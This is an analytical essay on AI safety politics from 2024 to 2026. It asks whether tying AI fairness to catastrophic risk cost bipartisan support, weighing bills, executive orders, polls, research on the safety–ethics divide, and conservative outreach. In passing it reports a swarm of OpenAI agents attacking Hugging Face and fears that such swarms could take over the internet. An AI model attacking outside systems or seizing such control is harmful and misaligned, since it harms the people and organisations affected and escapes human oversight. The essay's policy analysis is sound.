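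Newsom's complaint about the thresholds in SB 1047 looks less important because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also used a computation threshold to decide which models it covered. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. Both were Wiener's bills on catastrophic risk, and neither put fairness duties on developers, so fairness cannot explain why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other.

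Defenders of the association explanation could fairly reply that it is about Republicans, so a Democratic governor's veto doesn't count against it. SB 1047 shows that a bill on catastrophic risk can fail without being linked to fairness, but not how Republican senators would have treated Biden's order without section 7.

### The cases side by side

The table sets out the main cases in order of date, including several from earlier in the story.

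| Case | Fairness content | What happened | Bearing on the association explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, September 2024 | None in its main duties | A Democratic governor vetoed it after industry opposition | Against |
| S. 4178, US Senate, 2024 | Amended to forbid much fairness work | Left committee but never reached a final vote | Unclear, since time ran out |
| Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | A long civil rights section | Trump revoked all of it | Partly for, though he also complained of burdens on companies |
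| UK institute's new name, February 2025 | Britain dropped bias from the remit | Work on loss of control continued and funding later grew | Partly for, though alarming test results also helped |
| NIST's agreement with researchers, March 2025 | "AI fairness" appeared beside "AI safety" | NIST removed both terms | For |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Would have blocked fairness laws along with others | The Senate deleted it by 99 votes to one | Against |
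| SB 53, California, September 2025 | None for developers | Became law, but Sacks linked it with "Woke AI" | Mostly against |
| Federal scheme for testing models before release, June 2026 | None | Trump weakened it before signing | Against |
| Warnings from AI companies, September 2026 | None | Trump called the danger a hoax | Against |
| DNA screening rules, November 2026 | None | Trump's administration made them stricter | For, though suppliers also wanted binding rules |

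Adding up the last column would be a mistake, because some of these cases are much better evidence than others, and a different choice of cases would change the total.

NIST's agreement is the best evidence for the association explanation. Joining the consortium was voluntary and the contract regulated nobody, so a wish to deregulate does not explain the edit, and neither does competition with China. An official apparently went through a list of research topics and treated "AI safety" and "AI fairness" as the same sort of thing, which is what the association explanation predicts. But the official may just have been removing Biden-era vocabulary.

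Even there, the damage to work on catastrophic risk was limited. The institute's testing of models did not depend on that agreement, and within five months the White House had made dangerous capabilities a priority. The prediction that support would return after a government dropped fairness was therefore fairly accurate at first, but it has been less accurate since. By November 2026 the US institute had done no official fairness work for well over a year. Dropping that work may have helped the institute survive, but it had not brought much money or a permanent director.

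The most useful comparison is between the two federal measures of 2026, which came from the same administration and dealt with catastrophic risk but not fairness. One, the testing scheme, became weaker as officials worked on it, while the other became stronger. Basu reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider reviewing frontier models for up to 90 days before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI and that China would catch up in the meantime. The order that Trump signed in June allowed up to 30 days and let companies decline to take part.

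By contrast, the responsible DNA suppliers wanted binding rules on screening. The industry's position predicts both outcomes, and fairness cannot explain the difference because neither measure addressed it. The comparison is imperfect, since screening was also an older idea that both parties already understood.

The White House rejects the suggestion that industry sets its policy. Its spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listened to many different experts, and that an open line to technology leaders was a major reason for America's growing lead.

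### Republicans against the moratorium

In the summer of 2025 Congress came close to stopping most state regulation of AI for ten years. The House passed the moratorium as part of Trump's main budget bill, and not everybody who voted for it had noticed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman on the far right of the party, said afterwards that she would have voted no if she had known, according to Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is the name of Trump's political movement.)

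Cruz, who now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took charge of the moratorium in the Senate. Republicans could pass the budget bill there with a simple majority only if its provisions directly affected the budget. Cruz tried to satisfy this rule by making the ban a condition of funding, the Texas Tribune reported. States could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought a loophole in the wording also put $42 billion of broadband money at risk.

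The Texas Tribune listed four Republican senators among the most determined opponents of the moratorium: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members on the Democratic side. If all 47 opposed the moratorium, those four gave opponents exactly the 51 votes needed to remove it.

Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted a few kinds of law. The compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and Cantwell, who had both sponsored S. 4178 the year before, proposed an amendment to delete the whole provision, and the Senate passed the amendment in July by 99 votes to one.

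The result makes Republican opposition look stronger than it was. Only one senator voted against the amendment, so nearly all the moratorium's supporters must have voted to delete it, presumably because they would rather join a majority than lose. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". The four senators who took a risk by objecting early are a better measure of how far the party had moved.

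They did have powerful support outside Congress. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to the leaders of Congress, praising Trump's plan for American dominance in AI but refusing to give up their power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo laws the state had just passed to protect children, including rules on AI-made child pornography. Bannon talked about "tech bros" escaping regulation for a decade.

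None of these people defended fairness work. But the moratorium covered state laws on nearly every AI subject, including Colorado's law on discrimination, so deleting the moratorium protected that law too. Republicans were evidently willing to leave a fairness law in place to keep the laws they wanted. If the mere presence of fairness were enough to put them off, deleting the moratorium should have been much harder.

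Catastrophic risk was also part of the campaign. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas-based non-profit, planned advertisements for conservative audiences on Newsmax and Fox News streaming. The ads would feature conservative politicians who had expressed alarm about AI reaching superhuman abilities and "going rogue". According to The Texas Tribune, one of them was Cruz, who had told his committee a year earlier that the existential dangers were all theoretical.

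The group's chief executive, the campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, traced much of the unease on the right to religion. Many evangelicals believe that God made people in his own image and that nothing should replace them. Joe Allen, who appears on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors". The alignment camp came to fear superhuman machines through control theory and probability, but Allen takes a stricter position than most AI safety researchers on whether anyone should build them.

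Peyton Hornberger, who runs communications for the Alliance, described the movement as having "two big buckets" of concerns, acute harms and existential threats. This is bridging again, with children's safety in place of the racial bias in Harris's speech. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, testified to Congress that September, and Hornberger said such cases were waking people up. The Alliance joined a present harm to a distant one, much as Baum had recommended, and found a receptive audience on the right. So if the link with fairness did reduce support, it was probably because Republicans already disliked fairness work, not because joining present and future harms puts people off.

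The senators' victory was limited, because Trump signed his order against state AI laws five months later without needing their votes. In August 2025, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two new political committees that would oppose AI-sceptical candidates. These pledges are easier to connect with the industry explanation than with a dispute over racial bias.

### What voters think

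Officials made most of the decisions in the table, but they might have been responding to their voters. In one version of the association explanation, ordinary Republicans came to see fear of AI as a left-wing attitude.

Polls from September 2026 give little support to the idea that the link with fairness caused the losses. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) summarises a poll published by Politico in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Trump voters and Harris voters, 17 percent called this "almost certain to happen". Beall had told Woolf in 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were about equally unexcited by AI, so the similarity does not seem to be a fluke of one month.

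In another poll, 60 percent of the electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers", as did 65 percent of swing voters. Sixty percent also wanted the United States to slow AI development to make sure it was safe, "even if that means China gets ahead of us". The question thus included the administration's best argument against slowing down.

The questions were blunt, however, and people who call the end of humanity almost certain may partly be expressing general pessimism. The matching 17 percent figures cover only the most extreme answer, so supporters of the two parties could still differ on milder answers or on what the government should do. AI also didn't decide many votes. The pollster David Shor ranked it 22nd among voters' concerns, about level with crime. A Republican president could therefore disagree with most voters about AI without much political damage,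 at least so far.

These polls cannot show how adding fairness to a proposal would change its popularity, because none of the questions mentioned fairness. Pollsters could find out with an experiment that shows one random group a plan to test AI models for help with biological weapons, and another the same plan with a check for racial bias added. The difference between the two groups' Republicans would measure the check's effect on Republican support.

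The pollsters would also have to vary who proposed the plan. A Republican who reads about a check for racial bias may assume that a Democrat wrote it, and react more to the party than to the check. If support fell even when a Republican proposed the plan, fairness itself would be the likely cause. The results would still be better evidence about voters than about the few officials who revoked Biden's order or edited NIST's contract, since those officials hear from technology companies far more often than voters do.

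### The warnings of September 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 provided a late test of the association explanation, because AI companies themselves warned of catastrophe in terms unrelated to fairness. In early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned about AI's dangers. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reported that two Anthropic researchers had warned of human extinction in the not-too-distant future.

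On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development should slow, and Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right".

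Trump was in Ireland the next day. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify. In a long series of Truth Social posts on Monday 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

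Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stirring up the panic. Trump also argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

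Sacks had left his White House post by then but still advised the president. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". He has also spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Hashim and colleagues report that Sacks told Amodei and Altman that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they should slow down and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Otherwise, he would conclude that the warnings were another attempt at regulatory capture, or "an election-season psyop".

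Sacks was right that nothing prevented the companies from slowing down by themselves. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't, and Altman had said he wanted the government's help with international coordination for a similar reason. Sacks's accusation is also hard to reconcile with Trump's, because the leading companies would be foolish to seek rules for commercial advantage if those rules would bankrupt them.

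No press report of these exchanges quotes Trump or Sacks mentioning fairness, bias, DEI or "woke". Trump posted so much that day that he may have used one of these words somewhere, but it was not a main part of his case. Sacks had accused Anthropic of pushing "Woke AI" eleven months earlier, Trump had called the company woke in February, and its head had just given both men a reason to repeat the accusation.

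This counts against the strong version of the association explanation, even if the label is assumed to stick long after the fairness work has gone. It also suggests that "woke" was one of several available objections to AI regulation. By September 2026 few federal measures on AI still contained any fairness work, yet the objections to regulation continued. Musk's part in the exchange supports the same conclusion. He had been one of the loudest critics of woke AI since the Gemini episode, so nobody could dismiss his agreement with Amodei as concern for diversity, but Trump still dismissed the warning.

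Trump used a different association, with climate change. *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax* (Eastman, 2026), a sympathetic account, quotes his claim that the people predicting disaster from AI "are the same people" who had said climate change would extinguish the world. Cruz's list in 2024 had also included climate. Leaving fairness out of a policy would not weaken this comparison. Climate scientists and AI researchers both forecast a worldwide disaster from technical evidence that most people cannot check, and many of them ask governments to restrict a profitable industry. Somebody who rejected the climate warning as a hoax can therefore reject the AI warning in the same way.

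Republicans did not all follow the president. Vice President Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supported him, but Vance sounded gloomier, saying that people who found they were building Frankenstein should stop instead of asking the government for regulation. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who was in a close race, wanted a balance between AI's promise and its risks. Mike Rogers, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". In Colorado, a political committee that Trump had funded was attacking a Democrat for supporting data centres.

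Sacks had given his blessing to a campaign worth more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI policies in the midterm elections and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. Basu reported that people inside the AI companies had begun to fear that any warning about catastrophic risk would soon sound like opposition to Trump.

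## The case for joining the two causes and the case for separating them

In 2023 governments wrote AI bias and catastrophic risk into the same documents, but researchers on the two concerns still worked mostly apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this separation through co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords, and then a language model, to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from about 102,000 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. These categories are broader than catastrophic risk and fairness, since safety research also includes, for example, making models work reliably on unfamiliar data.

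Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-author links between researchers. They could connect 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with the 21.5 percent they would have expected if the camp labels had been assigned at random. The camps are therefore somewhat further apart than they would be by chance.

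Their most dramatic finding is less convincing. They write that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the camps, so the connection depends on very few people. In their detailed results, which cover authors rather than papers, the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes between the camps. But when they shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of this concentration is not specific to safety and ethics. They also classed half of the repeat authors as "mixed", because those authors' papers matched keywords from both lists.

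Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what was in the papers. They collected 3,555, up to July 2025, and had an AI model score each one for how seriously it dealt with the other field's arguments and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The scores sort the papers into four modes of engagement (19 papers had no full text online, so they left those out):

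| Mode | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Leaving the other field's positions alone | 3,373 (95.4 percent) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Placing both concerns side by side without working out how they interact | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Working on a shared problem while being open about what the fields still dispute | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 32 |

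The 95.4 percent is less bad than it sounds because it includes papers that had no reason to bring up the other field, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal. A paper on how a model stores information internally, for example, need not discuss hiring software. The small numbers are also rough. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores. Agreement improved after they reread the disputed cases alongside the model's explanations, which may have nudged them towards its answers. Still, even if the true figure were three times 59, bridging would be rare.

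The political link between bias and catastrophe therefore had little basis in shared research. Biden's order was closer to coexistence than to bridging. It had a section for each concern and few provisions that served both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value in that arrangement because it lets groups that disagree form a broad coalition and show regulators a united front, much as Stix and Maas had hoped. But it also lets each group use the other's concerns as cover without changing what it does.

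### What there is to bridge

"Bridging" can mean at least three things. People can bridge problems by working on questions that matter to both fields. They can bridge communities through shared conferences, jobs and friendships. Or they can try to bridge worldviews, the moral and political beliefs that made each camp care about its subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for bridging problems. They think the other two may be impossible, or even undesirable, because separate communities can pursue separate ideas without compromising on them.

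A good practical argument for this modest version is that safeguards interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier work showing that methods for making a language model less toxic can bias its predictions against marginalised groups. A team that tests only for toxicity would count such a change as an improvement. Both fields have also found that tests of AI models often fail to measure what they are meant to, and a better understanding of what a test can prove would help people check a model for bioweapons knowledge as much as for racial bias.

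So far, though, researchers have rarely tackled the two causes together on technical problems, which few politicians would denounce. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust against attack. About three in ten deal with moral reasoning, usually the question of whose values an AI system should follow, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers. Cruz and Trump objected to officials and companies deciding that same question.

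Roytburg and Miller argue that control and justice are complementary, and that a system cannot be truly safe unless it is also just. This seems to be more a definition of safety than a finding about it. A model could reliably refuse to help make a pathogen and still underrate Black job applicants, and an engineer could fix a failure of either kind without affecting the other.

They propose joint conference tracks, bias audits that use the alignment camp's methods for looking inside models, and shared benchmarks. One such benchmark would require a model to resist jailbreaking (tricks for getting past its safeguards) while also treating different groups fairly, which would expose any trade-off between the two. But a government tester ordered not to work on fairness could not use a combined score, so it would be wiser to publish the two results separately as well.

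Roytburg and Miller also say that policymakers copy the academic split and that the International AI Safety Report largely neglects bias. The January 2025 edition they cite has a section on bias, so this criticism fits the 2026 edition better.

### Keeping a distance

Under the mildest proposal for separation, which has circulated among effective altruists, people working on catastrophic risk would stay neutral toward AI ethics. They would neither form a single movement with it nor appear to oppose it or compete with it for attention. Proponents argue that many Americans see work on biased models as left-wing, so a close association with it is one of the likelier ways for catastrophic risk to become a partisan issue.

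Neutrality is hard to maintain when a bill forces a choice. In 2024, senators added a ban on fairness checks to S. 4178. The Future of Life Institute opposed the ban, but a strictly neutral group would have taken no position. Neutrality also depends partly on opponents, who can link the two causes themselves, as Cruz did.

The writer of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with the alignment camp, asks for more discipline. The essay describes an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth and then, between television appearances, posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The writer accepts that regulating AI is political, but wants campaigners to avoid "hobby politics", meaning any public position that their main goal does not require. There are three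 rules:

- Organisations should be formally nonpartisan and take no position on other subjects.
- The more public someone's role is, the more that person should keep quiet about other causes.
- Campaigners should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The essay's examples of hobby politics include housing, immigration and feminism, but not AI bias. Whether bias counts as a second cause depends on an older dispute about whether biased software is a small instance of the alignment problem or a separate problem that happens to involve computers. By the essay's test it often would count, since stopping a model from helping with a pathogen doesn't require auditing hiring software. But a campaigner who wants companies to open their models to outside inspection needs much the same rules for bias as for catastrophic risk.

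The essay's main historical example, climate campaigning, also suggests that message discipline can only partly prevent polarisation. Its writer thinks climate campaigners hurt themselves by commenting on every fashionable cause, but first gives two other reasons for the polarisation. Fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting climate change as a left-wing obsession, and the proposed remedies resembled things the left already wanted. AI companies have similar interests, and AI campaigners would still be proposing regulation even if they all stopped posting about housing.

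One commenter thought the movement had made the opposite mistake. The commenter argued that people worried about AI were "allergic to the left" and so lacked its wariness of the profit motive. Many had joined AI companies to make the technology safe, the commenter said, and ended up helping the companies race each other. The commenter conceded that the left concentrates on present harms, but did not think this justified refusing an alliance with it and courting a right that favours industry and war.

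The essay's writer replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't really work, which makes it an awkward partner for people who think AI may soon be able to kill everyone. The writer added that Republicans would hold the presidency until after the 2028 election, and that some of them, such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, were plainly worried. The reply is persuasive about the need for Republican votes but answers the complaint about the companies less well, because avoiding left-wing politics does not make anyone independent of their employer.

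### Lost leverage

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written days after the February 2025 Paris summit, Anton Leicht saw a problem beyond bad associations. In 2023, politicians knew little about AI and were happy to learn from experts, who could include warnings in their explanations. By 2025, politicians thought they understood the subject, and an aide could find out in minutes which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

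Leicht thought the movement lacked the three ordinary sources of influence that remained. Voters supported safety rules but did not base their votes on them. The rules were too politically risky and economically costly to pass quietly with support from both parties. And no party had adopted the cause. Catastrophic-risk policy was associated closely enough with Democrats "to suffer political retaliation", but Democrats did not care about it enough to enact it whenever they won. He noted that Democrats had said little when Vance dismissed safety in Paris.

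Joining the two causes may have done the alignment camp in particular more harm than good. The best explanation is that a cause one party attacks can still do well if the other party fights for it, but the alignment camp drew the attacks without gaining that support.

Leicht advised against renaming "safety" as "security" and carrying on as before, since politicians would notice the same people asking for the same laws. He also advised against taking "poisoned wins", such as strict state laws or alliances with environmentalists against data centres. He expected opponents to use every unpopular clause in these laws against the whole movement, and suggested that campaigners might even distance themselves from them.

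Events have only partly supported this advice. Britain's institute did well after changing its name in this way, although British ministers were a friendlier audience than Republicans in Congress. SB 53 did lead to the "Woke AI" accusation against Anthropic, as Leicht might have predicted. But the state laws also gave Congress a model to copy. When two members drafted a national law in 2026, Leicht later reported, they proposed a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier models.

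### A calculation with invented numbers

Much of this disagreement is about who will be in power. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose campaigners can back a joint bill, covering both catastrophic risk and bias, or a separate bill on catastrophic risk alone. Under a friendly government the joint bill passes with a chance of 0.6, because both camps lobby for it, and the separate bill with a chance of 0.4. Under a hostile government the chances are 0.1 and 0.3. The campaigners have to choose before they know which government they will face. If *p* is the probability of a friendly one, the chances of success are:

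- joint bill: 0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.5*p*
- separate bill: 0.4*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.1*p*

The joint bill does better only if a friendly government is more than 50 percent likely, since 0.4*p* must be greater than 0.2. At 50 percent, each bill has a chance of 0.35. At 30 percent, the separate bill leads 0.33 to 0.25, and at 70 percent, the joint bill leads 0.45 to 0.37.

The result depends heavily on the chances of passage assumed under a hostile government, 0.1 for the joint bill and 0.3 for the separate one. The gap between them represents the effect that the association explanation predicts, and the evidence for a large gap is mixed. If a hostile government mainly dislikes regulation, the separate bill's chance might be only 0.15. The joint bill then does better whenever a friendly government is more than 20 percent likely.

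The model also leaves out what happens after a bill passes. Suppose a friendly government is in office and has an even chance of losing to a hostile one, which would repeal the joint law with a chance of 0.8 and the separate law with a chance of 0.3. The chance of passing and surviving is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the joint law and 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 for the separate law, so the joint bill's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. A repeal rate as high as 0.8 is more realistic for an executive order than for a statute.

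The model also leaves out the value of passing each bill, which differs between the two camps, so they could agree on every probability and still want different bills. A separate bill on catastrophic risk gives a fairness researcher nothing. If a bill on fairness alone would have a 0.4 chance of passing under a friendly government and a 0.05 chance under a hostile one, the joint bill is the better route for fairness work whichever government wins.

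Real bills also change along the way, as S. 4178 did, and each choice affects the next. A camp that drops its partner to please a hostile government may get less help from that partner when a friendly government returns.

### The cost to fairness work

Most people who recommend separating the two causes care chiefly about catastrophic risk, and they tend to consider only the harm to their own cause. But fairness work has suffered considerably, losing official backing in Washington and London while testing for dangerous capabilities continued in both.

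Loyalty from the alignment camp probably would not have prevented this. Republicans attacked fairness work itself, and if Leicht is right, the alignment camp had little influence to offer. Fairness work may lose more from separation under a friendly government, when it could otherwise draw on the attention that catastrophic risk attracts, as Harris did in 2023.

Some fairness researchers would be glad to separate the two causes, because they have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control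 group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This pointed towards distraction, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the many tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

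This is good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of alarming coverage, since each participant saw the headlines only once. It also doesn't address the more serious version of the complaint, which concerns money and officials' time. A foundation that gives a grant for alignment research cannot spend the same money on audits of hiring software, even if its trustees worry about both.

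Campaigns may also recruit more people by focusing on present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public activity, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate to the story. Concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. That list does not include racial bias, so a campaigner could accept the case for starting with present harms and still leave out fairness.

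### New allies on the right

Some campaigners have done roughly this with conservatives. In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who describes himself as a conservative and a patriot, addressed the National Conservatism conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, many of them administration staff. The speakers included Hawley and Russell Vought, who signed the guidance on "woke AI" three months later. Miller published the text of his talk as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

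Miller told the audience that superintelligence would ruin five things they valued: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He put the chance of extinction well above 50 percent, but because many listeners seemed "weirdly unconcerned", he spent most of the talk on the other four. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take people's jobs and never assimilate. He also predicted that AI tutors would teach children the values of the secular Bay Area left.

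That last argument is a form of bridging, because Miller joined catastrophic risk to a worry about AI bias against conservatives. He also brought in several other issues, including immigration and Christianity, which are second causes in the LessWrong essay's terms. A speaker who talked this way to Republicans would have trouble with a Democratic audience afterward.

Kaj Sotala, who liked the idea of reaching out to conservatives, objected that Geoffrey Miller had demonised much of the AI safety community along with the industry. Miller's talk placed "Rationalists", many of whom belong to the alignment camp, among the people who treat superintelligence as a new god. Sotala expected this to make listeners distrust some of the people who understood the technical problem best. Miller replied that moral stigma was campaigners' main power, and that technical safety work often helped companies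 look responsible while they pushed ahead. The exchange suggests that alliances with the right can also have drawbacks, in this case damage to the reputation of the alignment camp's own researchers.

Larger organisations followed. In March, Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported on a coalition that includes the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. The coalition planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and on advertisements featuring parents, creators and workers.

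Public First Action, a bipartisan non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, has tried to speak to each party separately. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes the group's three political committees. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and the third supports both. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million.

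In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans in the midterms. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the project began with more than $7 million of ads for lawmakers including Hawley, Senators Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Representative Byron Donalds. Further ads would back Republicans who had supported tighter control of semiconductors and other sensitive technology, or had kept a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who helped found the group, said companies had spent millions telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation", and that Republicans knew better.

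This is a practical form of separation in which the same donors pay for different arguments. It fits the essay's rule about champions on both sides, but it has weaknesses. Anyone can trace some of the money to a company that Trump has called woke, and Leicht had warned on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, in May 2025 that transparent opportunism can hurt AI policy with both parties. On the other side, Leading the Future, an industry-backed committee that wants lighter regulation, still had $31 million at the end of June after passing $20 million to its affiliates. Spending also doesn't guarantee a result, as when Jobs and Democracy spent heavily on Alex Bores, a New York candidate known for supporting AI safety, and he lost the Democratic primary.

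A broad alliance can also make it harder to accept a narrow bargain. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the Great American AI Act, a draft presented in 2026 by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state rules on frontier models into enforceable federal law and given the US institute more money. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

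Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First Action's committees, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the loss of state laws to civil rights violations and school shootings. The advertisements left out the bill's safety provisions. Leicht thinks the groups were bound by the alliance that had defeated the moratorium. That alliance included Democratic activists, right-wing populists, unions and child-safety campaigners. Most of these partners would never trade state laws for rules on frontier models.

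Leicht liked the draft and admits that this colours his judgement. He also thinks it would probably have failed anyway, and that the groups may be right to wait for a better offer. He proposes having many more organisations, each making the case for AI safety in the language of a different political camp and free to strike its own deals. The unions and child-safety groups might object, since some of those deals would presumably be at their expense.
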